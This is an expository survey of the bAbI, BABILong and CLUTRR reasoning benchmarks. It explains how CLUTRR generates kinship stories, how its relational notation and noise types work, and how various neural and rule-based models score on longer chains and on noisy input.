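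A failure on task 16 is therefore weak evidence that a type of network can't make the inference, because training may just have got stuck. This weakens the comparison with software testing, where a failed check is supposed to locate the fault. A pass in the best of ten runs shows that the network can learn the task, but not that it does so reliably. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018) aimed, among other things, to reduce the differences between runs in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*. Later networks passed all twenty tasks after joint training on 10,000 questions per task, including those in *MEMO* (2020), with an average error of 0.21%, and *PonderNet* (2021), with 0.15%.

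### What the networks stored and what the stories give away

Henaff and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a network can pass the tasks by keeping track of events. They trained a version of EntNet on task 2, with one memory cell for each person, object and place, and then looked up which word each cell's content most resembled. After a story that ended with a question about the milk, the milk's cell was closest to "garden", the correct answer. The cells for the football and all four people also held their correct locations, though the question wasn't about them, so the network had apparently tracked the whole scene. The cells for places held nothing useful, probably because no question in task 2 asks who is in a room.

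In another experiment, two agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid and the network had to report where they ended up. An EntNet trained on sequences of up to 20 steps had an error rate of 0% at 40 steps, 1% at 50 and 8% at 80. A network that had only memorised typical answers could not have been this accurate on the longer sequences.

Other evidence suggests that models used shortcuts. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested models given only the question or only the story. The story-only models lacked the question they were supposed to answer, yet they scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks and on some tasks matched the model given both.

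A score of 50% is far below the pass mark and not always hard to reach, since several tasks have only yes or no as answers and random guessing would do nearly as well. The cases where the story-only model matched the full one are more damaging, because the question contributed nothing to the score in those cases.

Task 16 shows that such a result can be hard to interpret. In the reprinted stories, the question is always about the one animal whose colour is not stated, so a model given only the story could work out the question and then make the full inference. Even a perfect story-only score would not prove that the model had skipped the inference. But naming the most common colour takes no inference and should be enough to score above 50%. To tell these strategies apart, one would need to hide something the inference depends on, such as the sentence that says what kind of animal Lily is.

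### Passing with rules and graphs

A system can also pass the tasks because its designers have supplied most of the reasoning. *Dynamic Adaptive Network Intelligence* (Searle and Bingham-Walker, 2015) describes DANI, a program that turns each story into a graph, with people, objects and places as points and their relations as links. It answers a question by following a path through the graph. The designers sorted bAbI's words into classes such as names, colours and places, and specified how the program should use grammatical words such as "to", "from" and "of".

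With 1,000 training questions per task, DANI had an average error of 0.6% and stayed within the 5% limit on every task, including task 16, where its error was 3.6%. Training took about a second on a laptop. On task 19, which asks for directions between rooms, a version without the word classes reached zero error with only three stories, or 18 sentences. Weston and colleagues' best memory network had an error of 64% on that task, and they reported that even 10,000 examples didn't solve it. They thought path-finding required a general search procedure inside the network. DANI had such a procedure from the start, because it answers questions by finding a path.

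The two rule-based systems described earlier, the rule learner and Yang and colleagues' combination of a language model with handwritten rules, do comparably well. Anyone can inspect their inferences, so there is little doubt that they carry out multi-step deductions. But the scores alone don't establish where that ability came from. DANI's designers gave it a way to represent the bAbI world and a way to search it, while a neural network has to learn at least part of both. Judging whether a system has learned to reason therefore requires knowing what it was given, in addition to its score.

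### New combinations of old skills

The twenty tasks test most skills separately. In task 2, a model must track an object that someone is carrying, and in task 11, it must work out whom a pronoun refers to. A model could pass both and still fail on a story that combines them, such as one where Daniel picks up the milk, "he" goes to the kitchen, and the model must say where the milk is.

Tamari and colleagues built Dyna-bAbI to test such combinations. Their generator lets researchers choose which skills a story combines, so they can train a model on separate skills and test it on new mixtures. *What's my model inside of?*, the thesis that includes this work, reports that the benchmark exposed limitations of the best models of the time on these mixtures. The researchers also tried to improve the results by adding to the training data. The failures matter because a general ability to follow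 events should carry over to a story that mixes two familiar kinds. Passing a bAbI task shows only that a model can handle more stories like those it was trained on, since each test set closely resembles its training set.

### Facts buried in books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bAbI questions but makes each story harder to find by scattering its sentences, in order, through the text of old books. The filler can be any length, and the released versions run up to 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). All twenty tasks are available, but the main results cover only the first five, which leaves out task 16.

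Most of the models were general language models that had not been trained on the tasks. Even with no filler, their median accuracy was 99% with one supporting fact, 64% with two and 38% with three. Small networks had passed all three tasks eight years earlier, after training on thousands of examples. Evidently, a trained network's pass did not predict how a much larger model would perform when given the same stories in a prompt.

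Models did worse when filler text was added to the tasks. Kuratov and colleagues counted 85% accuracy as satisfactory. With one supporting fact, most models met that standard only up to about 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. With two supporting facts, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro met it without filler, and no model met it with filler. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), found that GPT-4-Turbo failed over three quarters of its 128,000-token window.

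Searching the text first didn't solve the problem. Kuratov and colleagues used a standard retrieval system to select the sentences most similar to the question and passed only those to the model. Accuracy was about 60% with one supporting fact and worse than guessing with two or three. If the question is where the milk is, the system can find "Mary got the milk there", but "Mary travelled to the hallway" doesn't resemble the question. The two-look-up memory network had a similar problem on task 16.

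Kuratov and colleagues took GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and added a memory that it carries from one 512-token segment to the next. They trained it on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. After this training, it outperformed GPT-4, lost little accuracy at 128,000 tokens, and still worked on texts of more than 10 million tokens. A related version answered one-fact questions in texts of 50 million tokens. The models generalised impressively to longer texts, though the kind of question stayed the same.

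These models date from 2024 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Much of the newer work uses BABILong to test engineering changes to a model's memory. *STILL* (2026) restricted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a store of 256 tokens. With its method, accuracy on one-fact questions was 100% without filler, but fell to 45% at 1,000 tokens, 22% at 2,000 and 10% at 4,000. A competing method fell to 3%. The decline shows how much such a small store loses, not the limit of the unrestricted model. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) uses the first five tasks at 64,000 tokens to test whether faster processing lowers accuracy by more than three points. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains models on the three-fact task at lengths of up to 8,000 tokens and tests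 them at up to 128,000.

*Voltic* (2026) points out that BABILong's released sets for different text lengths don't contain exactly the same questions, so lower accuracy on longer texts may partly reflect harder questions. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models on 200 BABILong questions, and all three did better with the full text than with retrieved passages. This agrees with the earlier retrieval results, but the texts had at most 4,000 tokens and the margins of error overlapped.

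*Millie 2* (2026), which tests a large model running on phones, constructs its questions most carefully. It places the supporting facts between 580,000 and 966,000 tokens before the question. A program confirms that each question has at least one supporting fact whose removal changes the answer or makes the question unanswerable, although a model can still guess.

### The case for a minimum test

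Weston and colleagues could accept nearly all of these criticisms, since they had presented the tasks only as a minimum. Many later models also passed without meeting the conditions they had set. A single model was supposed to learn all the tasks without being tuned for each one, from at most 1,000 questions per task and without marked supporting facts. Under those conditions, the Universal Transformer has the best result in the table, passing 15 of the 20 tasks. EntNet passed all 20, but it used a separate network for each task and trained each on 10,000 questions. Henaff and colleagues stressed that learning from 1,000 remained an open problem.

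The other part of the defence is that the tasks were for developing methods that would then have to work on real data. The record on this is fairly good. Weston and colleagues said the tasks directly influenced both end-to-end and dynamic memory networks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' end-to-end memory network also predicted the next word in newspaper text slightly better than comparable recurrent networks. Santoro and colleagues' relation network scored 95.5% on CLEVR, the test with pictures of coloured blocks, compared with 92.6% for people, although CLEVR is artificial too.

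EntNet's success on the bAbI tasks carried over less well to other text. Henaff and colleagues tested it on filling in missing names in passages from children's books. The full version got 48.4% right. A simpler version, without much of the mechanism for updating its memory cells, got 61.6%, the best result among networks that read the passage only once. The best network that could reread the passage got 73.2%.

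## How CLUTRR builds a family story

A bAbI test set closely resembles its training set. CLUTRR is designed to let researchers control how far the two differ. Its generator builds the logic of a story before adding any words, so researchers can keep particular wordings or sequences of relations out of training, or test a model on longer chains than those in its training set.

Sinha and colleagues build each story with a program that generates a family, picks one relation for the model to infer, works backwards to *k* facts that imply it, and turns those facts into prose.

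### A family and sixteen rules

The program begins with a random set of men and women, some of them married and some with children. Researchers can set the number of generations, the number of children and the chance of marriage. The program then applies its composition rules repeatedly until it has derived every other relationship it can, such as grandparent, aunt and nephew.

The rules are gender-neutral. The paper lists sixteen of them, but *Introducing CLUTRR*, McGill University's blog post about the project, gives the number as fifteen.

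| Relation derived | Combinations that give it |
|---|---|
| Grandchild | child's child; spouse's grandchild; grandchild's sibling |
| Grandparent | parent's parent; sibling's grandparent |
| Child | child's sibling; spouse's child |
| Parent | sibling's parent; child's grandparent |
| Sibling | parent's child; sibling's sibling; child's uncle or aunt |
| Child-in-law | child's spouse |
| Parent-in-law | spouse's parent |
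| Nephew or niece | sibling's child |
| Uncle or aunt | parent's sibling |

A model has to learn more than sixteen rules because the stories and answers use gendered words. Each rule joins two links, and each link can lead to a man or a woman, which makes 64 cases. In two of these, a son has a husband or a daughter has a wife. If the generator only marries men to women, 62 cases remain, which is the number of rules *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives for the benchmark.

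Sinha and colleagues chose the rules to avoid ambiguity, but some remains. For instance, the grandparent of someone's child may be that person's parent-in-law instead of their parent. Mohsenvand found nine test stories out of 1,048 from which the rules derive two different answers.

### Which way the notation runs

The paper writes the rule about a spouse's grandchild like this:

[grand, X, Y] ⊢ [[SO, X, Z], [grand, Z, Y]]

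The relation before the ⊢ follows from the two after it. "SO" stands for "significant other", and "grand" here means a grandchild. The prefix "inv-" reverses a relation, so "inv-grand" means a grandparent.

[r, X, Y] should be read as "Y is X's r". The rule then means that Y is X's grandchild if Z is X's spouse and Y is Z's grandchild, which is true in CLUTRR's families. If [r, X, Y] meant "X is the r of Y", the rule would make a grandchild's spouse a grandchild. All sixteen rules are sound on the first reading. Only the three for a child's child, a parent's parent and a sibling's sibling are also sound on the second, because they work the same in both directions.

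The paper's main text can easily lead a reader to the wrong choice. It introduces the notation with [grandfatherOf, X, Y], which looks like "X is the grandfather of Y", and with a rule that puts two fathers in a row, which is true on either reading. In square brackets the grandfather actually comes second, although the grandfather rule quoted earlier in round brackets puts him first. The appendix is clearer because it explains that the gender of Y decides whether the answer is "grandfather" or "grandmother". The labels in the blog post's diagram add to the confusion, because an arrow from A to D means that D is A's daughter, but an arrow from D to G means that D is G's mother.

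In the released data, a relation describes the second person named relative to the first. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CLUTRR* reproduces a training story in which Lillian and her daughter April visit Lillian's mother, Ashley. The record gives the first fact as ('April', 'mother', 'Lillian'), meaning that Lillian is April's mother. The question is the ordered pair ('April', 'Ashley'), and the answer is "grandmother". If the names were swapped, the answer would be "granddaughter".

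### Backwards from a nephew

Suppose the program picks the fact that Pedro is Roger's nephew. The notation for a nephew or niece is "un", so the target is

[un, Roger, Pedro]

Only one rule gives a nephew or niece, the one about a sibling's child. The program looks for people in the family who fit it and replaces the target with two facts:

[sibling, Roger, Nancy], [child, Nancy, Pedro]

For *k* = 3 it has to break up one of these as well. It picks one at random, then picks a random rule that derives it. Three rules give a sibling and two give a child, so there are five possibilities, provided the family contains the necessary people. If the program picks the second fact and the rule about a child's sibling, the result is

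[sibling, Roger, Nancy], [child, Nancy, Cynthia], [sibling, Cynthia, Pedro]

In one of the paper's sample stories, Roger meets his sister Nancy and her daughter Cynthia at the mall, and Cynthia's brother Pedro is about to star in a show. The model has to predict how Pedro is related to Roger.

Logicians call this method *backward chaining*. A program normally uses it to prove something, and stops when it reaches known facts. CLUTRR instead breaks up a known fact, that Pedro is Nancy's son, to lengthen the chain. Each replacement adds one fact, so reaching *k* facts takes *k* − 1 replacements, although the paper describes the procedure as *k* iterations.

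The facts in a story without noise always form a single path between the two people in the question. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) treats this as a weakness of the benchmark, because the most successful neural methods exploit it. A method designed to combine relations along one path doesn't need a step for deciding which facts belong together.

### Forwards to a grandson

A model has to reverse the process. In another of the paper's stories, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The question is how Brett and Jim are related. For the pair (Brett, Jim), the answer is Jim's relationship to Brett.

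The story calls Brett Frank's father, but a chain that starts with Brett needs the same fact from the other side, with Frank as Brett's son. The reader must turn it around, which none of the sixteen rules does. The chain is then

[child, Brett, Frank], [sibling, Frank, Boyd], [child, Boyd, Jim]

A child's sibling is also a child, so the first two links give [child, Brett, Boyd]. A child's child is a grandchild, so combining this with the last link gives [grand, Brett, Jim]. Jim is a son in the story, so he is Brett's grandson.

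Combining the last two links first does not produce an answer. Jim is Frank's nephew, because he is a sibling's child, but no rule covers a child's nephew. This is because a son's nephew may be related to the son only through the son's wife. A model that combines relations two at a time must therefore choose a workable order or try more than one.

### Turning facts into prose

In the 2018 prototype, Sinha and colleagues had only two or three fixed sentences for each relation, such as "A is the wife of B". To make the relations harder to find, they added eight sentences about each person's job, hobbies, politics and so on. The stories were repetitive, so for the 2019 version they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the prose.

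Each worker received a set of facts and wrote a short story that mentioned all of them. The worker also saw the relation that the facts implied and was told not to reveal it. Other workers then reviewed the stories for grammar, missing facts and revealed answers. Reviewers unanimously approved 79% of the paraphrases, and only those went into the benchmark.

Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 paraphrases for chains of one, two and three facts. The paraphrases contain 3,797 different words, compared with about 150 in bAbI. On average, two paraphrases of the same facts share only about a fifth of the words that appear in either one. There are about 93 paraphrases for each single relation but fewer than ten for each combination of three.

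Collecting paraphrases for longer chains would have been impractical because the number of combinations grows quickly with length. In the prototype, a family with three generations and three children per couple had 20 distinct sequences of three relations, 978 of six and 2,814 of seven, before counting gender. Longer stories were also harder for the workers to write well. Sinha and colleagues instead replaced the names in the short paraphrases with empty slots, so a program could join several paraphrases and fill in new names.

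CLUTRR builds the story about Brett and Jim this way. The paper also presents the first part, about Frank, Brett and Boyd, as a complete story with *k* = 2, where the question is how Brett is related to Boyd. A second paraphrase adds Boyd's son.

The joined stories are logically sound but sometimes hard to follow. In one sample with *k* = 4, the chain runs from Kenneth to his mother Theresa, her son Ronald, his sister Raquel and her father Samuel. The story begins with the last link, as Raquel and Samuel go shopping. It also uses "her" for Kenneth and Ronald, who are both listed as male in the data.

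Such slips matter because a model may have no other clue to a person's gender. The generator draws names from a list of 300, but for most of the models in the paper, Sinha and colleagues replaced the names with the shuffled markers borrowed from Hermann and colleagues. With "Kenneth" hidden, a reader who relies on the pronoun would take him for a woman. Numbering people in order of appearance instead would have let a model learn which positions usually matter.

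The model receives the two people as an ordered pair and chooses their relation from a fixed list. Sinha and colleagues avoided written questions because the wording might give away part of the answer, a problem that Kaushik and Lipton had found in other tests.

### What the test stories hold back

A model could do well on new CLUTRR stories without combining any relations if it had seen the same sentences or sequences in training. Sinha and colleagues use three hold-outs to prevent this.

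CLUTRR reserves 20% of the paraphrases for the test stories. A model that has learned to associate a particular sentence about a baseball game with the answer "grandson" can't use that association if the sentence never appears in the test. It has to work out the relations from unfamiliar wording.

CLUTRR also holds back 10% of the sequences of relations from training, but only those with more than two links. Otherwise, a model could memorise that child, sibling, child makes a grandchild without working out the intermediate step. When the sequence is new, the model must build the answer from shorter combinations. Two-link sequences all stay in training because each one is a rule, and a model would have no fair way to learn a rule it had never seen.

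The third hold-out is chain length. The models train on chains of two and three facts, or two to four, and the test includes chains of up to ten. A model can't solve the longer chains with a table of memorised sequences, or with a procedure whose fixed number of steps is too small. A chain of three facts takes two uses of the rules, and a chain of ten takes nine. The text also gets longer, so failure on long chains doesn't by itself show that a model can't combine relations.

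The generator's documentation, GitHub's *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, sets out what happens without the first two hold-outs.

| Sequences of relations in the test | Paraphrases in the test | Difficulty, according to the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Same as in training | Easy, because the data leak |
| Same | New | Medium |
| New | Same | Possibly still easy for language models |
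| New | New | Hardest |

The generator defaults to its easiest setting, so a researcher who runs it without the right options gets a much weaker test. The documentation describes an 80–20 split of sequences between training and test, while the paper reports holding out 10%. Scores on newly generated stories may differ from the original ones because of this discrepancy alone.

### Noise as extra paths

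The facts that answer a question form a path through the family, and CLUTRR can add noise facts as a second path. The three kinds of noise differ in where the second path meets the first. In the table, the answer depends on the path Brett – Frank – Boyd – Jim, and the added people are invented.

| Kind of noise | Where the added path runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Starts and ends on the original path | Brett – Ada – Boyd |
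| Irrelevant | Starts on the original path and ends elsewhere | Jim – Rosa |
| Disconnected | Never touches the original path | Omar – Lena |

Supporting noise gives a second route to the answer. If Ada is Brett's wife and Boyd's mother, a reader can skip Frank and still work out that Jim is Brett's grandson. (In bAbI, by contrast, a supporting fact is one needed to answer the question.) Irrelevant noise adds a relative who doesn't help to connect Jim with Brett, such as Jim's sister Rosa. Disconnected noise concerns people who have no stated link to anyone in the question.

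In one released training story with supporting noise, Verdie's father is Henry, her sister is Amanda, Amanda is Henry's daughter, and Amanda's grandfather is Kyle. To work out how Kyle is related to Verdie, a reader needs only to know that Amanda is Verdie's sister and Kyle is Amanda's grandfather. The facts about Henry create a loop by adding a longer path from Verdie to Amanda.

Supporting noise can also make a question easier. For their own test set, Yang and colleagues added one relation between any two of the four people on the path, except the pair in the question. If the extra fact were that Boyd is Brett's son, two facts would be enough instead of three. A higher score with supporting noise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores distractions well.

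The files identify the type of noise by number. In the generator's documentation, 1 means no noise, 2 supporting, 3 irrelevant and 4 disconnected. Hugging Face's explanation swaps 2 and 3, but its list of files follows the generator's numbering. Anyone who relied on the explanation would attribute the results for supporting noise to irrelevant noise, and vice versa.

### How well people do

Sinha and colleagues tested two groups of people on stories without noise. One group was Mechanical Turk workers with a time limit, and the other was trained evaluators with pen and paper and unlimited time. Both groups rated the difficulty of the puzzles from 1 to 5.

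| Chain length | Crowd workers, % correct | Trained evaluators, % correct | Average difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.8 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 77.3 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 47.7 | 100 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 100 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 40.6 | 100 | 4.5 |

The time limit was 30 minutes, but the crowd workers spent an average of only 83 seconds on each puzzle, while the trained evaluators spent about six minutes. The workers' low scores on longer chains probably reflect a lack of effort more than an inability to solve the puzzles. Even so, 40.6% is far above the roughly 5% expected from guessing among about twenty relations.

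The perfect scores suggest that careful readers can recover the intended answers, which is a little surprising given the faulty labels that other researchers later found. But the scores aren't a direct benchmark for models that have to learn the kinship rules from examples. The human study also stopped at six facts, although models are tested on up to ten, and Sinha and colleagues left human tests on stories with noise for future work.

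### Versions and splits

Most researchers use six ready-made sets of stories, called splits, that Sinha and colleagues released with the paper. The first two in the table test systematic generalisation and have no noise. The other four test robustness to noise and use chains of two or three facts. Each of these four has test stories with all three kinds of noise, as well as clean ones. The short names come from Hugging Face's copy, and the original files have names such as "data_089907f8".

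| Split | Training stories | Test stories | Number for training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gen_train23_test2to10 | *k* = 2–3 | *k* = 2–10 | 9,074 / 2,020 / 1,146 |
| gen_train234_test2to10 | *k* = 2–4 | *k* = 2–10 | 12,064 / 3,019 / 1,048 |
| rob_train_clean_23_test_all_23 | No noise | All kinds | 8,098 / 2,026 / 447 |
| rob_train_sup_23_test_all_23 | Supporting noise | All kinds | 8,123 / 2,031 / 447 |
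| rob_train_irr_23_test_all_23 | Irrelevant noise | All kinds | 8,079 / 2,020 / 444 |
| rob_train_disc_23_test_all_23 | Disconnected noise | All kinds | 8,080 / 2,020 / 445 |

*Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories Assessing Systematic Generalisation in Neural Models* (Li and Minervini, 2022) used all six to allow comparison with the original results. The comparison is only approximate, because Sinha and colleagues averaged their scores over ten runs, each with newly generated stories and 100 test stories per chain length.

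Other researchers use only one of the generalisation splits. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) uses the first, and *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) describes a set of about the same size with the same chain lengths. Scores on the two splits aren't interchangeable. Mohsenvand's system, which combines a language model with a separate reasoning network, scored 66.6% on the first split, which trains on chains of two and three facts, and 64.6% on the second, which adds chains of four. Training on longer chains should help, so the second split's test stories may be harder.

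Some papers use their own variants. *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) reports 15,083 training examples, the sum of the second split's training and validation stories, but 823 test examples instead of 1,048. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses a new sample of 3,073 stories with chains of two to ten facts.

The number of possible answers varies as well. Sinha and colleagues list 22 relations, Hugging Face lists 21 because it leaves out "brother-in-law", and Mohsenvand uses 20. Twenty fits the printed rules best, because they produce nine relations, or eighteen once gender is added, and "husband" and "wife" bring the total to twenty. None of the rules produces a brother-in-law or sister-in-law.

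The benchmark also has several versions. The prototype was version 0.1, and the 2019 release is CLUTRR 1.0. The later version 1.3 code corrects some of the errors in the original paraphrases and families, and Yang and colleagues used it to generate 400 test stories. CLUTRR-S is a simpler and cleaner variant. On stories without noise, Yang and colleagues' combination of GPT-3 and handwritten rules scored 68.5% on CLUTRR 1.0, 97% on their version 1.3 stories and 100% on CLUTRR-S.

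A CLUTRR score may come from a model that was given no story text. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the original CLUTRR paper already gave some models the prose and others the graph of facts behind it.

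## Training on short chains and testing on longer ones

In 2019, none of the models that Sinha and colleagues trained on short CLUTRR chains could reliably combine ten facts, not even a network that received the facts as a graph. By 2023, several networks with graph input scored above 90% on ten-fact chains by repeatedly merging two neighbouring relations into one.

### What counts as a new combination

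A test story that repeats a sequence of relations from training, but with different people, measures ordinary test accuracy. If the story also contains noise facts, it measures robustness to noise, because the model must select which facts to use.

Systematic generalisation needs a different kind of question. Write the relations in a story as *r*₁, *r*₂, ..., *r*ₖ. The hold-outs that Sinha and colleagues used amount to two conditions:

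1. The whole sequence *r*₁, ..., *r*ₖ never occurs in training.
2. Every two-relation rule needed to reduce it to a single relation does occur in training.

In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained models on chains of two, four and six facts. They called testing on three or five facts *interpolation* and testing on seven to ten *extrapolation*. The main CLUTRR experiments test extrapolation, because the models train on the shortest chains and are tested on longer ones.

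### The 2019 length experiment

Sinha and colleagues trained each model on chains of two and three facts, or two, three and four facts, with 5,000 stories for each length. They then tested it on every length from two to ten and averaged the results over ten runs.

Six of the models read the stories as text. Two were bidirectional LSTMs that differed in how they summarised the story. The third was the relation network that had done well on bAbI, and the fourth was MAC, a network designed for CLEVR that makes several passes over its input. The last two used BERT with its weights frozen. One put a small classifier on top of BERT, and the other, BERT-LSTM, added a trainable LSTM between BERT and the classifier. Gontier and colleagues later pointed out that nobody had fine-tuned BERT on the task, so these scores probably understate what it could have learned.

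The seventh model, a graph attention network, received the facts as a graph. It represents each person as a vector. In each round, it updates each person's vector with a weighted average of messages from that person's neighbours. Each message includes the label on the link between the two people.

The graph network was almost perfect on new sequences of three facts. BERT-LSTM was the best of the text models but was well behind the graph network. Every model got worse as the chains grew. Training on chains of up to four facts improved every model's results on long chains, and the graph network improved the most. Sinha and colleagues attributed the text models' weaker results mainly to difficulty reading unfamiliar wording, and tested that explanation separately.

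Difficulty with reading can't explain why the graph network's accuracy also declined. In a later comparison in *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, a graph attention network trained on chains of two to four facts scored 99% on chains of five, 80% on chains of seven and 68% on chains of ten. Part of the reason may be that the 2019 network used only three rounds of message passing. Information moves one link per round, so a person's vector can reflect only facts up to three links away. In a chain of ten, information from the middle four facts reaches neither of the two people in the question. The network could still get those facts from its summary of the whole story, but the summary doesn't easily preserve their order.

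### How a loop confuses a graph network

Sinha and colleagues used only chains of two and three facts in the noise experiments. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained on clean stories.

| Model | Clean | Supporting noise | Irrelevant noise | Disconnected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 58 | 76 | 70 | 49 |
| LSTM with averaging | 53 | 64 | 76 | 45 |
| Relation network | 49 | 58 | 59 | 50 |
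| MAC | 63 | 71 | 69 | 59 |
| Frozen BERT | 37 | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| BERT-LSTM | 67 | 66 | 55 | 50 |
| Graph attention network | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |

The four text models without BERT did better when the stories contained supporting or irrelevant noise. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the added sentences gave clues to people's genders, which the models needed to answer correctly. The gain is therefore weak evidence that those models can ignore distractions.

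The graph network's accuracy fell from 100% to 24% with supporting noise, although the noise adds a second valid route to the answer. In a clean story the graph is a single line, so everybody has at most two neighbours. When Ada, Brett's wife and Boyd's mother, joins the story about Brett and Jim, the graph has a loop and Boyd has three neighbours. Boyd now receives one message through Frank, which encodes that he is the brother of Brett's son, and another through Ada, which encodes that he is the son of Brett's wife. Both make him Brett's son, but the network never had to merge two routes in training. Its attention weights add up to 1, so the message from Ada takes weight away from the message through Frank, which the network had learned to use, and Boyd's vector becomes a blend unlike any in training.

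The network could learn to handle loops if it trained on them, but that caused a new problem.

| Graph network trained on | Clean | Supporting noise | Irrelevant noise | Disconnected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stories | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |
| Supporting noise | 92 | 98 | 50 | 92 |
| Irrelevant noise | 92 | 77 | 93 | 85 |
| Disconnected noise | 75 | 78 | 56 | 96 |

After training on loops, the network scored 98% on supporting noise but only 50% on irrelevant noise. According to Sinha and colleagues, it had learned to follow every path, because every path in a loop leads to the answer, and it kept doing so when one path did not. Training on irrelevant noise gave the best results overall, because the network had to learn which path to ignore.

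The CLUTRR paper also reports that disconnected noise caused no drop, but its table shows the graph model's accuracy falling from 100% to 80%. The model can't pass messages between unconnected people, so the extra facts probably affected the answer through the summary of the whole graph.

The text models gained much less from training on noisy data. The LSTM with attention scored 70% on tests with irrelevant noise when trained on clean data, but 51% when trained on data with the same kind of noise.

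### Five facts, two at a time

A person with pen and paper can solve a chain of any length by shortening it. Suppose Clara's brother is Hugo, Hugo's mother is Ruth, Ruth's other son is Paul, Paul's daughter is Mia, and Mia's brother is Theo. How is Theo related to Clara?

| Chain from Clara to Theo | Rule applied next | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| brother, mother, son, daughter, brother | A sibling's parent is a parent | Ruth is Clara's mother |
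| mother, son, daughter, brother | A parent's child is a sibling | Paul is Clara's brother |
| brother, daughter, brother | A child's sibling is a child | Theo is Paul's son |
| brother, son | A sibling's child is a nephew or niece | Theo is Clara's nephew |

Each step combines two relations into one, leaving a shorter chain of the same kind. Someone who can do every such step correctly can therefore solve a chain of any length by repeating the process, without learning new rules. A model that treats each whole sequence as a separate pattern may fail on chains longer than those it was trained on.

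As with Brett and Jim, joining the relations in some orders leads to a pair that CLUTRR has no rule for. In the third row, joining "brother" with "daughter" would make Mia Clara's niece, and there is no rule for a niece's brother. At least one order always works, because the generator built the chain by splitting relations, and one can undo the splits in reverse order.

Small errors also add up. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it solves a chain of *k* facts with probability

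*p*^(*k* − 1)

At *p* = 0.95, accuracy is 90% for three facts and 63% for ten. To score 97% on ten facts, a model has to get about 99.7% of the steps right. A model can look nearly perfect on the lengths it trained on and still do badly on long chains.

### Working backwards from the answer

*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that tries to prove a possible answer by backward chaining. To prove that Theo is Clara's nephew, it looks for a person Z who is Clara's sibling and whose child is Theo. Each of these conditions becomes a new goal, which the network either finds among the story's facts or splits again. Here Z is Paul. After three more splits, all the goals are facts stated in the story, and the completed proof is the table above in reverse order.

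An ordinary logic program would need the rules in advance. This network, a *Conditional Theorem Prover*, learns them. It represents each relation as a vector, and in the simplest version it turns the goal's vector *g* into two subgoals by multiplication and addition:

first subgoal = *W*₁*g* + *b*₁

second subgoal = *W*₂*g* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the numbers in *W* and *b*. The network scores the match between a subgoal and a stated fact from 0 to 1, based on how close their vectors are. A proof gets the score of its worst match, and a goal gets the score of its best proof. This scoring is smooth enough for training by gradient descent.

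An older design, the neural theorem prover, tried every rule on every goal, which soon became too slow. Generating a few rules for each goal keeps the search small. Minervini and colleagues tried two other ways of generating them, one that mixes the vectors of known relations and one that looks up rules in a learned memory. They could also read the rules by finding the known relation nearest to each generated vector. Two of the rules were that a child's child is a grandchild and that a spouse's child is a child, and both are in CLUTRR's own list.

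The same splitting procedure applies at every depth, so training on short proofs helps with long ones. After training on two to four facts, the simplest of the three versions scored 95% on chains of ten, and the other two scored 91% and 90%. The task was a little easier than the original because it used nine gender-neutral relations. The models' settings were selected in two ways, using newly generated graphs with either three or nine facts. Selecting settings on nine facts provides some information about long chains, even if the network never trains on them.

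### Attention between pairs of people

An ordinary transformer keeps one vector for each word or person. To record that Ruth is Clara's mother, Clara's vector must contain both the relation and the person it leads to. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, suspected that this double duty made it hard to generalise. Their network instead keeps a vector *x*ᵢⱼ for every ordered pair of people *i* and *j*, and updates it through every possible third person *l*:

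αᵢₗⱼ = softmax over *l* of (*Qx*ᵢₗ · *Kx*ₗⱼ) / √*d*

*a*ᵢⱼ = *W* Σₗ αᵢₗⱼ (*V*₁*x*ᵢₗ ⊙ *V*₂*x*ₗⱼ)

*Q*, *K*, *V*₁, *V*₂ and *W* are learned matrices, *d* is the length of the vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. If *i* is Clara, *j* is Ruth and *l* is Hugo, the pair Clara–Hugo holds "brother" and the pair Hugo–Ruth holds "mother". The weight α can be high for Hugo because these two relations can be combined, and their product can then represent "mother". These two pairs and Clara–Ruth form a triangle, which gives *triangular attention* its name.

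One layer can carry out many such steps at once. While it works out how Clara and Ruth are related, it can do the same for Paul and Theo. Mohsenvand notes that each layer of this kind can double the number of links covered, so *L* layers cover up to 2ᴸ links. Four layers would be enough for ten facts. The network had eight, all with the same weights, so a step learned in one layer was available in the others.

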